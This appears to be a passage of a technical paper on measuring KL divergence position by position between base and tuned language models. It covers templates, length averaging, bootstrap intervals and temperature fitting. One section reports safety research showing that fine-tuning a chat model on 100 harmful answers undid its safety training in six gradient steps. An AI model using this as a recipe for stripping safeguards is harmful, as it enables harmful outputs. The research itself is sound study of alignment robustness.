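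Amini and colleagues' DPO experiment on film reviews comes close to such a test. The total KL was 6.76 nats, so if DPO selected a component, that component had a starting weight of at most 0.12%. If half of the original model's reviews were already positive, selecting those would have given a KL of only 0.69 nats. In that case, DPO must have done more than select positive reviews, for instance by favouring the most enthusiastic ones.

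A KL that stays well above zero throughout long responses is also hard to reconcile with selection. Bach and colleagues reported a late KL of half a nat per position for Llama-3.1-8B, which would total 50 nats over a hundred positions. If the tuned model had sampled that text, the starting weight would have to be about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, too small to count as a habit of the base model. *SAVeR$^2$*, an RLVR study, also reports sustained KL on safety data, but this is weaker evidence against selection because the fixed responses in its dataset may be ones the trained model would not write, and selection does not limit the total KL on such text.

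The same experiment by Zhao and colleagues included two SFT models, one trained on three examples and the other on 4,000. The KL for the base model with URIAL fell to about zero, but the KL for both SFT models stayed higher throughout, and was highest for the model with more training. The opening gave the plain base model whatever information URIAL supplied, but it did not make the base model match the SFT models, so SFT had changed something that three examples in a prompt do not.

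Memorisation may explain some of the gap after training on 4,000 examples, because the 25 test responses came from the same dataset of about 4,000 and the model went through its training data 15 times. It can hardly explain the result for the model trained on three examples. These are SFT models scored on text from GPT-4 Turbo, so the result doesn't establish what preference tuning does.

### How common are assistant replies in the base model?

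One can estimate the starting weight by sampling from the base model and counting suitable replies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether base models' responses to 500 maths questions answered the question or just continued the text. Given only the question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested.

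The Qwen2.5 models already answer all of these questions, so selecting answers over other continuations would add no KL ($\log 1 = 0$). Any KL after further training must come from changes in how the model answers. The rate of answering is only an upper limit on the probability of answering like an assistant, because a base model may answer every question without an assistant's particular length, tone and layout.

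*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compares Llama-2-7b with its chat version on open-ended questions by measuring the overlap in word stems between responses. When the prompt included example answers from the chat model and a short summary of the target answer, the base model's responses overlapped with the chat model's by 0.33 on one dataset. This was close to the 0.34 overlap between the chat model's own responses to the same question. On questions about disputed topics, the two figures were further apart, at 0.31 and 0.36. The paper concludes that tuning captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour without extending it.

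However, the summary gives the base model much of the content, and the method picks the closest of five base responses. The result shows that a prompt can get the base model to write such replies, but not that the model writes them often. With a plain prompt, it seems to write them rarely. Its responses to the disputed questions averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and usually gave both sides. Lake and colleagues describe one tuned response as combining information from several base responses. If the base model almost never combines that information in a single response, the starting weight is small and the limit on the total KL is high.

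### Giving the base model a refusal opening

Refusals are a good test of how a base model continues an assistant's opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, along with the first words of a refusal, and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
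|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned versions gave no harmful responses with any of these openings. Without one, the rate of harmful responses was 0% for the Llama model and 2.1% for the Gemma model.

The most effective refusal opening removed nearly all of the difference in harmfulness between base and tuned models. Base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues. Comparing "I apologize" with "I apologize, but I cannot" supports the idea that each token changes the probabilities of what follows. An apology can still lead into an answer, though adding "but I cannot" makes this much less likely.

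The experiment measures harmful responses rather than probabilities, so it doesn't show that the KL was small after the opening. For example, a base model might refuse in one blunt sentence where the tuned model adds advice and a list of helplines. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary answers, because "Sure" doesn't determine the content of an answer about dogs the way "I apologize, but I cannot" commits a response to refusing.

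The preceding text also affects what a model learns during training. Qi, Panda and colleagues used SFT on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers to undo Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training. Before this fine-tuning, the model's loss was much higher on the first few tokens of the answers than on later ones. The gradients were also larger on those first tokens, and the predictions there changed most. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

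When a safety-tuned model is trained on harmful answers, it probably has less to learn at later positions, because the opening of a harmful answer is improbable for the model but the rest is fairly predictable given that opening. The same could happen when a base model learns to write like an assistant. This would help explain an early peak in the amount of change after DPO. The DPO loss gives every token's log-probability equal weight, but a token whose probability is already near 1 contributes almost no gradient.

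### The prompt is part of the prefix

The text before position 1 matters for the same reasons. Most tuned models expect a chat template, a fixed format with special tokens or labels that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A base model may have seen few or no examples of this format. It has seen more plain questions but doesn't reliably answer them. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt makes the base model more likely to reply as an assistant would. If they raised the probability of assistant replies from 5% to 80%, the highest possible KL at position 1 would fall from 3.00 to 0.22 nats, even though neither model's parameters had changed.

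Liu and colleagues measured how much the template alone can change a base model's behaviour. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems for two Qwen2.5-Math base models under greedy decoding.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
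| Template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The DeepSeek template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. It reduced the larger Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy to zero, but it made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the format closest to its training data. In a comparison of a tuned model with this base model under the DeepSeek template, part of the difference would come from the template's effect on the base model.

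*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) scores how well base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering, first with a plain prompt and then with the Qwen chat template. The tuned model scored higher than its base model at every size under both formats, but the average margins of the tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were much larger with the chat template. The format therefore affected the size of the difference but not its direction, which matters for a positional profile because it plots sizes. These scores are not KL divergences, so they can't show how much of a gap at position 1 comes from the template.

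Worked examples affect a model's responses, as a template does. With Llama-2-7b, Lin and colleagues got an average quality score of 2.90 out of 5 using a plain template, 3.18 using examples in a basic style, and 4.33 using URIAL. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's general instruction made little difference. They then broke the examples down and rated Mistral-7B-v0.2 from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of instructions and questions.

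| What the prompt contained | Score on the first question |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 |
| The three questions without answers | 5.90 |
| The three answers without questions | 6.94 |
| Each answer after the wrong question | 5.04 |
| All three questions with their answers | 6.99 |

The answers alone did nearly as well as the complete examples, which suggests that the model mainly needs examples of what an assistant's reply looks like. Mismatched answers gave worse results than no answers. Base models prompted with URIAL also scored lower than most official tuned models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL, while its tuned version scored 8.27. A base model with examples in its prompt therefore usually only approximates the tuned model.

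### Controlling the template

The basic control is to give the base and trained models the same template. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), an RLVR study, gives each base model the prompt used for its trained counterpart. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which trains seller models of four sizes with reinforcement learning, also uses identical prefixes for the base and trained models of each size. However, its templates add 10 tokens before the response at two sizes and 14 at the other two. The study kept each size's own template on the grounds that a format absent from a model's training would disturb it more than the four-token difference does.

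When both models get the same template, any difference between them comes from the weights, but it may not reflect a change in how the model answers. At position 1, the difference may arise simply because the tuned model was trained on the template's special tokens. Giving both models a plain question avoids this problem but takes the tuned model out of its usual format. *LLM DNA* (2025), which predicts from models' responses whether one descends from another, found that dropping the template for tuned models improved accuracy by 1% to 3%, and recommends doing so for comparisons with base models. The gain is small compared with the spread of about 5 percentage points in the results.

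Running both models under both formats is safer. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this design to separate the effect of the weights from that of the template. If the KL at position 1 is 2.4 nats with the chat template and 0.5 with a plain question, the difference between the models at that position depends heavily on the format. But the 1.9-nat difference is not the template's share of the change, because KL divergences measured after different prefixes are not parts of one total.

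*The Price of Format* (2025) changes the prompt in finer steps to study how varied the responses are. The first version uses the full template, the second replaces the special tokens with meaningless placeholders, the third keeps only plain labels for the user and assistant, and the fourth is a bare instruction. Running both models on each version would show whether the gap at position 1 depends on the special tokens themselves or on any sign of a conversation.

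It also helps to measure how much a template changes the predictions of one fixed model. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) gives a model the same message labelled as coming from the user, the assistant or the system, and computes the KL between the predictions at each shared position. It compares this with the KL from changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the message, such as "hospital" to "school". Applying this comparison to a base model would show whether the template has a larger effect than a small change of wording.

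A further control is to add worked examples to the base model's prompt, but not the tuned model's, and score the tuned model's responses with both. By the chain rule, the per-position KL terms still sum to the total KL, which is now between the tuned model and the prompted base model. If the peak at position 1 nearly disappears, a short prompt can reproduce most of tuning's effect on the opening. Any divergence left at later positions reflects changes that those examples could not reproduce.

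### Changing the opening

To separate the two explanations for the decline, one has to change the opening while keeping the models and the prompt the same. The KL at later positions should then differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Opening supplied to both models | If tuning left later predictions alone | If tuning selected assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the tuned model | Low | Low |
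| Neutral | Low | High |
| Typical of the base model | Low | High, then lower if the tuned model still gives other replies some weight |

A neutral opening is one to which both models assign the same probability, such as the plain start of a factual sentence. The log ratios of its tokens should therefore sum to nearly zero. Such a sum means that the opening has not changed the weight of assistant replies in the selection model and gives the base model no evidence about which kind of text it is processing. Several different openings are needed because any one might lead into words that tuning affected.

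Another control keeps the position fixed and changes how much of the tuned model's text comes before it. In an ordinary profile, position and the amount of tuned text increase together. An experimenter can separate them by taking the first $k$ tokens of a tuned response, letting the base model write the rest up to position 20, and computing the KL at position 21. This is repeated for $k = 0, 1, 2, 5$ and $20$, with many continuations for each. Some continuations will end before position 21, and the number lost should be reported for each value of $k$.

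If the KL at position 21 is low even at $k = 0$, tuning changed little there, regardless of the opening. If it is high at $k = 0$ but drops within the first few tokens, the opening is producing the decline. If it stays high even at $k = 20$, tuning changed the later predictions in a way that the base model doesn't match even when given the tuned model's own text.

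## Averaging over responses of different lengths

Responses differ in length, so every positional profile averages over fewer responses at later positions. In the experiment just described, for example, some continuations would end before position 21. A curve may fall because the two models differ less later in a response, or because the responses with the highest KL have already ended.

### Three averages

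Suppose a study scores $n$ responses. Let $L_i$ be the length of response $i$ including its end marker, $D_{i,t}$ the KL at its position $t$, and $n_t$ the number of responses with at least $t$ tokens. One option is to average only over the responses that reach position $t$:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i:\, L_i \ge t} D_{i,t}$$

Another is to divide the same sum by all $n$ responses, so that a response that has ended counts as zero:

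$$Z_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, L_i \ge t} D_{i,t} = \frac{n_t}{n}\, S_t$$

By the chain rule, the values of $Z_t$ in this version add up to an estimate of the total KL per response, provided the tuned model sampled the responses. Amini and colleagues justify the zeros by treating the end marker as a state that a response never leaves. Once the marker appears, both models assign it probability 1 at every later position, so the KL there is zero. *Sparse but Critical* uses the same approach in its proofs to give every response the same length.

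The zeros are correct only if the model ended the response itself. If the software stops a response at a limit of 1,000 tokens, the KL at later positions is unknown, and the sum covers only the first 1,000 positions.

The remaining option is to average by relative position, which is a token's index divided by the length of its response. Token 5 of a 10-token response and token 50 of a 100-token response both have a relative position of 0.5. Researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and average within each bin.

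### A decline that no response shows

Suppose half the responses have 10 tokens and a KL of 0.5 nats at every position, while the other half have 100 tokens and a KL of 0.1 nats at every position. Two of the averages fall with position even though the KL doesn't fall within any response.

| Average | Positions 1 to 10 | Positions 11 to 100 | Sum over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only responses that reach the position | 0.30 | 0.10 | 12.0 |
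| All responses, with ended ones at zero | 0.30 | 0.05 | 7.5 |

The average over surviving responses drops to a third of its earlier value after position 10 because the short responses, which had the higher KL, have ended. The preceding text has no effect on the KL in this example, but the curve looks like one where the opening brings the base model's predictions closer to the tuned model's. Averaging by relative position gives a flat line at 0.3, which is the right shape.

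Counting ended responses as zero makes the drop steeper, but the resulting curve still correctly divides the total KL among positions. Its values add up to 7.5 nats, the average of the short responses' total of 5 and the long responses' total of 10, while the values for surviving responses add up to 12. However, the curve would fall even if every response had the same constant KL, because responses end, so it doesn't show how much the models differ in responses that reach a given position.

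Refusals could produce a false decline in a study that includes harmful requests, as Lin and colleagues' did. If a tuned model's refusals are short and contain many tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, they raise the average at early positions but not at later ones, where only the ordinary answers remain.

When short responses drop out of the average, they can also hide a real decline in KL. Suppose there are equal numbers of 10-token and 100-token responses. The short ones have a constant KL of 0.1, and the long ones start at 0.5 and fall to 0.3 after position 10. The average over surviving responses is then 0.3 at every position, although the KL falls in every long response.

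### When relative position misleads

Suppose tuning changes only the first five tokens of every response, with a KL of 1 nat at each of them and zero afterwards. If we count positions from the start and average over the responses that reach each position, the plot correctly shows 1 nat through position 5 and zero after that.

On a plot of relative position, those five tokens take up the first half of a 10-token response but only the first 5% of a 100-token response. With equal numbers of each, the average curve is at 1 nat for the first 5% of the plot, 0.5 nats from there to the halfway point, and zero after that. With a wider mix of lengths, the curve would slope down gradually. A reader could wrongly conclude that tuning affected the whole first half of a typical response, when it affected only five tokens of a long one.

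The result also depends on how we average the tokens in each bin. In the earlier example, with ten bins, each short response has one token in every bin and each long response has ten. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives 0.3. Pooling all the tokens in a bin gives 0.136, because ten of every eleven tokens come from long responses.

Too many bins cause a different problem. With 100 bins, a 10-token response has tokens in only ten, so the average jumps between 0.1 and 0.3 even though every response is flat. This doesn't happen if there are no more bins than tokens in the shortest response.

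### Means per token and per response

Many studies report a single average for a whole dataset. That average also depends on how much weight long responses get. In the first example, one short and one long response together contain 15 nats of KL and 110 tokens. Pooling the tokens gives a mean of 0.136 nats per token. Averaging within each response, and then over responses, gives 0.3 nats per token.

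Both figures are correct. The mean per token is the expected KL at a token picked at random from all the text, so longer responses count for more. The mean per response is the expected KL at a token picked at random from a randomly chosen response.

In their study of distillation, Bao and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each response and then over responses. They did this because their training method rewards each token only for its immediate effect, and they contrast it with earlier work by Gao and colleagues, which used the KL of whole responses. In the example, the first measure would give 0.3 nats and the second 7.5 nats, so figures from such studies cannot be compared without the response lengths.

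Training objectives involve the same choice. DAPO, one of the RLVR methods in *Sparse but Critical*, divides its sum over a group of answers by the total number of tokens in the group. A long answer therefore influences the update more than a short one.

A tuned model that writes longer answers can appear to have changed less. Suppose two tuned models differ only in the length of their answers. For both, the KL totals 4 nats over the first five tokens and is 0.02 nats at every later position.

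| | 50-token answers | 250-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total KL per response | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Mean KL per token | 0.098 | 0.036 |

The two models have the same KL at every position they both reach. But the model with longer answers has about a third of the other model's mean KL per token, and almost twice its total KL. If a study reports only one of these figures, which model appears to have changed more depends on the figure it reports.

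The extra length may itself be an effect of tuning. Suppose that, at the end of a complete answer, the base model gives the end marker a probability of 0.5 and the tuned model gives it 0.01. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL at that position is 0.64 nats. The tuned model then usually continues, and each additional token with a low KL reduces the mean. Making the end marker less likely therefore adds to the total KL but can reduce the KL per token.

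Preference tuning can change response length substantially. On Lake and colleagues' disputed questions, the chat version of Llama-2-7b wrote about eleven times as many words as the base model. A relative position of 0.5 would fall near word 19 in a typical base response and near word 206 in a typical tuned one. Aligning profiles along the two models' texts by relative position would therefore compare points with very different amounts of text before them.

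### Profiles that use relative position

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team reported the mean and median JS divergence by relative position in the answers that the DAPO and SimpleRL models gave to the 2024 AIME problems. For both models, the average divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle, and rose modestly near the end. The team links the early peak to decisions about how to approach a problem, and the late rise to the format of the answer and the decision to stop.

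Relative position works well for finding the late rise because every answer ends at 1.0, whatever its length. In a plot that counts tokens from the start of each answer, the endings would be scattered over hundreds or thousands of positions.

Averaging within bins shows less about the early peak. In a 2,000-token answer divided into 100 bins, the first bin holds 20 tokens. Its average divergence is 0.03 whether the divergence is 0.6 at the first token and zero at the other 19, or 0.03 at all 20. Training would have changed one word in the first case and slightly changed a whole sentence in the second.

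The percentile bands around the average were wide, and high divergences were scattered throughout individual responses. The smooth curve therefore doesn't describe a typical response. Since most positions had a divergence near zero, a small minority of positions determines the mean. The early peak could mean that more responses changed there, that the changes there were larger, or both. To separate these effects, one can plot the share of responses with a divergence above 0.1 at each position, and the average divergence among those responses.

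The team found a similar pattern in a smaller maths model trained with DAPO under two limits on how far a token's probability could rise. In both versions, divergence peaked at the start and had a smaller rise near the end. The peak was higher under the tighter limit. After SFT, Qwen2.5-32B's divergence was elevated throughout the response and higher still near the start. An early peak can therefore occur whether or not training also changed the rest of the response. These results concern RLVR and SFT, so they don't show what pattern preference tuning would produce.

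*Think Outside the Policy*, an RLVR study from October 2025, uses relative position because, it argues, absolute positions can be misleading when solutions vary in length. It divides each token's position by the length of the solution and sorts the results into 100 bins. The study measured the share of shifted tokens along answers to MATH-500 problems to compare ordinary GRPO with a variant it introduces, in-context steered policy optimization. In this variant, one of the eight practice answers to a problem can come from a prompt that includes a worked example.

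The methods had similar shares of shifted tokens over the first 60% of the solutions. After that, the share fell steeply with GRPO and more slowly with the new method. The study concludes that the GRPO model returned to the base model's likely outputs later in the solutions, and interprets this as a sign that the model had stopped exploring alternatives.

Averaging by relative position is reasonable here if each stage of a solution grows in proportion to the solution's length. But the difference after 60% could also arise if the two models divide their solutions differently. Suppose the GRPO model finishes its working at the 60% mark and then restates the result, while the other model keeps working until the 80% mark. The base model can easily predict restated text, so the GRPO curve would fall earlier even if both models had changed equally at each stage. One could test this by marking where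 the final answer first appears in each solution and comparing the text before and after it.

### Plotting a profile

The choice of axis depends on where in the response the change is expected. A greeting or the opening of a refusal takes roughly the same number of tokens whether the response is short or long, so the plot should count tokens from the start. A second plot should count backwards from the end, because closing reminders and differences in when the two models would stop otherwise appear at a different position in each response. A third plot, showing position as a fraction of response length, is useful when the responses have stages that grow with length, as many mathematical solutions do.

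Responses that reached the token limit were cut off, so their full length is unknown. They belong in the plot by position from the start, but not in the plots by position from the end or by relative position.

The plots that depend on the final length also need the exact KL at each position, summed over the whole vocabulary. The log ratio of a sampled token averages to the KL only when the choice of which tokens to average doesn't depend on that token or on what came after it. Counting positions from the end breaks this condition, because the last token is always the end marker. If the tuned model gives the marker a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.1, the log ratio at the last position is always 1.61 nats, but the exact KL there is only 0.51 nats, again assuming that the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

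A second line below the curve should show how many responses remain at each position. Multiplying the average over the remaining responses by the share that remain gives the average that counts finished responses as zero, so readers can work out either average from the plot. The line also shows where the curve becomes unreliable. If 30 of 1,000 responses reach position 900, and the KL has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats at both position 1 and position 900, the standard error grows from 0.05 to 0.27 nats, even if the responses are independent.

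The plot should also include the mean and the median. If 5% of responses have a KL of 4 nats at some position and the rest have zero, the mean is 0.2 nats and the median is zero. The mean is needed to compute the total KL, while the median shows whether at least half the responses changed at that position.

One can check whether a decline comes from the loss of short responses by grouping the responses by length and drawing a curve for each group. In the first example, this gives a flat line at 0.5 for the short responses and another at 0.1 for the long ones. A simpler check is to keep only the responses with at least 100 tokens and plot their first 100 positions, so that the same responses contribute to every point. The result then applies only to responses that long, which may answer different kinds of prompts from the short ones.

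Length groups need more care when comparing two tuned models. If one model usually writes 80 tokens and the other 300, the group from 50 to 100 tokens contains the first model's ordinary answers and the second model's unusually short ones, which may be mostly refusals or answers to simple questions. Using only prompts where both models' answers fall in the same group compares the models on the same prompts, but it may leave few prompts to study.

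### How uncertain is the curve?

Percentile bands like those in *Sparse but Critical* show how much responses differ from one another. A confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the study has measured the average and, unlike the bands, becomes narrower as the number of responses grows.

The usual formula for that interval, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, assumes that the observations are independent, but tokens in the same response are not. Each token is part of the prefix for all later ones, and a response that refuses a request may have a high KL at many positions. A set of 1,000 responses with 300 tokens each therefore contains much less information than 300,000 independent observations.

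Responses to the same prompt are also related, most clearly at position 1, where the exactly computed divergence is the same for all of them. The Qwen Pilot Team used 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, which gives 960 answers but at most 30 distinct divergences at position 1. Treating the answers as independent would make the standard error there too small by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7.

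At later positions, answers to the same prompt have different prefixes and become less alike. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

A correlation of only 0.1 among 32 responses to the same prompt multiplies the variance by 4.1, which doubles the standard error. More prompts therefore usually improve a profile more than extra responses to the same prompts. At position 1, extra responses add nothing if the researcher has computed the exact sum.

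Resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap, takes both kinds of dependence into account:

1. From the original prompts, draw the same number at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all its responses with all their tokens.
3. Recompute the whole profile, including the number of responses that remain at each position.
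4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the values at each position as the interval.

When two models are compared on the same prompts, each resample should use the same draw of prompts for both. Prompts that are difficult for both models then affect both curves together, which usually narrows the interval for the difference. The same applies to two positions on one curve. A test of whether the KL falls between positions 1 and 20 should compute the drop in each resample instead of checking whether the intervals at the two positions overlap.

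The intervals in step 4 apply to one position at a time. On a plot with 100 positions, we would expect about five intervals to miss the true value even if the method worked perfectly, so a small bump at a single position is weak evidence of a local change. With 30 prompts, the intervals also tend to be somewhat too narrow, because the resamples cannot include kinds of prompts that the original set lacks.

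In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, the exact-sum estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11 nats across fresh sets of responses to the same 512 prompts. That is the right figure for their purpose of comparing estimators, but it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the KL differed between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats, choosing 512 prompts at random would add a standard error of 0.13 nats, and sampling more responses to each prompt would not reduce it.

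## Sampling temperature and truncated distributions

Sampling settings also affect a positional profile, because they change which responses the models write and can change the probabilities that go into each KL. A language model's raw output is a score for every token, called a logit. To turn the logits $z_v$ into probabilities, the software divides them by a temperature $T$, exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1:

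$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Temperature 1 gives the model's own distribution, which the examples so far have used. A lower temperature moves probability towards tokens that were already likely, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. If only the model's own probabilities are available, raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the distribution at temperature $T$.

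Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches $p$. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

### Generation temperature and comparison temperature

Temperature can affect a measurement in two ways. The generation temperature is used when a model writes the scoring text, so it determines which prefixes occur and how often. The comparison temperature is applied to the two distributions before computing the KL divergence, so it changes the result even when the prefix is fixed. If a report gives only one temperature, it may be unclear which one it is.

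The dog example shows the effect of the generation temperature. As before, the KL at position 2 is 0.02 nats after "Sure", 0.10 after "The" and 1.50 after "What". The comparison temperature is 1 throughout.

| Generation temperature | Average KL at position 2, tuned model's text | Average KL at position 2, base model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.453 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.586 |
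| 2 | 0.148 | 0.610 |

The average over the tuned model's text is seven times as large at temperature 2 as under greedy decoding, because 7% of the responses at temperature 2 start with "What" and none do under greedy decoding.

At position 1, the prefix is always the prompt, so the generation temperature does not affect the exact KL. The comparison temperature has a large effect. The KL of the tuned model against the base model is 0.84 nats with both models at temperature 2, 2.40 at temperature 1 and 5.16 at temperature 0.5. Base ranks are the same in all three cases because, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) explains, dividing every logit by the same constant cannot change the order of the tokens.

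The chain rule applies only if the tuned model generates responses at the same temperature that the comparison uses for its probabilities. If it generates responses at temperature 0.5 and the comparison uses temperature 1, the per-position values no longer add up to the KL between the two models' distributions over responses. Estimates from a single token also become biased. In the dog example, drawing the first token at temperature 0.5 gives an average log ratio of 2.84 nats, but the KL at temperature 1 is 2.40 nats.

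Temperature can also change the quality of the text, especially for base models. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science and maths exam questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% when the settings changed from temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9 to temperature 1 without truncation. Its instruct version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The same change of settings can therefore alter the text used for scoring much more when the base model generates it than when the tuned model does. Very high temperatures are of little use for either kind of model. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, no base model produced more than 30% valid outputs at temperature 3, and almost no outputs were valid at temperature 5.

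Temperature 1 without truncation is the default for studying how training changed the weights, since the DPO loss uses those probabilities. Researchers studying how an assistant behaves in use have good reason to generate text with its usual settings instead.

### When only confidence changes

Suppose a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and tuning does nothing except lower the temperature to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rounding. The KL of the tuned model against the base model is 0.057 nats, although no token has changed rank. The KL falls to zero if the tuned model is compared at temperature 2 with the base model at temperature 1, because the two models differ only in confidence.

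Preference tuning can have an effect similar to lowering the temperature. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested the calibration of an RLHF model, meaning how well the probabilities it gave its answers matched how often they were correct. The model looked very badly calibrated at first, but using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed this. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature change cannot repair. The result also concerns answers to evaluation questions, so it doesn't show that a temperature of 2.5 would remove most of the KL along ordinary responses.

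One temperature does not work equally well for every model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) chose the temperature that brought a model's probabilities closest to a known reference distribution. This reduced the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama-3-70B.

### Fitting one temperature to a pair of models

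To separate a general change in confidence from other changes, one can find the temperature at which the base model best matches the tuned model. Adjusting only the base model is convenient because the tuned model stays at the temperature that produced the scoring text, so the chain rule still applies with the adjusted base model in place of the original.

1. Divide the prompts into two sets.
2. On the first set, find the single base temperature that minimises the average KL of the tuned model against the base model over all positions.
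3. On the second set, compute the KL at each position with the base model at temperature 1 and again at the fitted temperature.
4. Plot both profiles and report the fitted temperature.

One can also fit the temperature using sampled tokens alone, by minimising the base model's average negative log-probability on text sampled from the tuned model. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes the same calculation for calibrating a model after RLHF, with responses from an SFT dataset as the target text. Greedy text would make the fitted temperature too low, because it contains only the tuned model's most probable token at each position.

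The fit divides the total KL exactly into two parts. Let $q_t^*$ be the base model's distribution at the fitted temperature. Over the positions used in the fit,

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t^*) + \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t^* \,\|\, q_t)$$

The last sum is the KL that the temperature change alone would produce, and the sum before it is the KL that remains after the fit. The equation holds because $\log(q_t^*/q_t)$ is a multiple of $\log q_t$ plus a constant, and because at the best temperature the average of $\log q_t$ over all positions is the same under the tuned model as under $q_t^*$. It holds only for the total, so the KL at a single position can rise after the fit.

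Suppose the dog response has 100 positions after the first. At each one, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the tuned model has the same distribution as the base model at temperature 0.5. The best single temperature for the whole response is then about 0.54.

| | Base model at temperature 1 | Base model at fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| KL at position 1 | 2.40 | 4.1 |
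| KL at each later position | 0.118 | Below 0.002 |
| Total KL | 14.2 | 4.3 |

About 70% of the total came from greater confidence. The fit makes the peak at position 1 larger, because a sharper base model is even less likely to output "Sure". If the fit had flattened the profile, a general change in confidence would have been enough to explain the early peak.

The fit should use one temperature for all positions. Fitting a separate temperature after every prefix would remove changes unrelated to confidence. At position 1 of the dog example, the best separate temperature makes all three words equally likely under the base model. This reduces the KL from 2.40 to 0.74 nats, even though the tuned model is more confident than the base model and prefers a different word.

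*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measured the average distance between a Llama model's answers and reference distributions of answers to the same questions. The distance was 0.22 for the original model, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. Fine-tuning the model on such distributions reduced it to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. One temperature therefore achieved about half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and separate temperatures improved the match slightly more than fine-tuning did. But choosing the separate temperatures required knowing the reference distribution for each question.

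An intermediate option is to fit a separate temperature for each position, shared across all prompts. This would show whether tuning sharpened the opening of the response more than the rest, as the entropy figures for Mistral's SFT checkpoint suggested.

Another approach is to match the two models' entropies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* did this for Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with RLVR. On one set of maths problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, about the same as the base model's at 0.6. Entropy matching is useful for comparing how widely two models explore, but it doesn't minimise the KL, because two models with equal entropy can still prefer different tokens.

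### How falling entropy can produce a decline

Even if tuning lowered the temperature equally at every position, the KL could vary along a response, because the effect of a given temperature depends on how the base model's probability is distributed across tokens.

| Base probabilities | Entropy in nats | KL after sharpening at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.057 |
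| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.118 |
| 0.99, 0.007, 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.010 |

Sharpening does not change a uniform distribution, and it changes a distribution very little when one token is already almost certain. The KL divergence it produces is at most $-\log q_{\max}$, where $q_{\max}$ is the base model's highest probability. If that probability is 0.99, the limit is about 0.01 nats.

Under a uniform change in confidence, the KL falls by a factor of twelve if a response moves from predictions like those in the third row to predictions like those in the fourth. The KL can also rise as the entropy falls, as it does from the second row to the third. Where tuning changes which token the model prefers, the KL can be large even if the base model was nearly certain.

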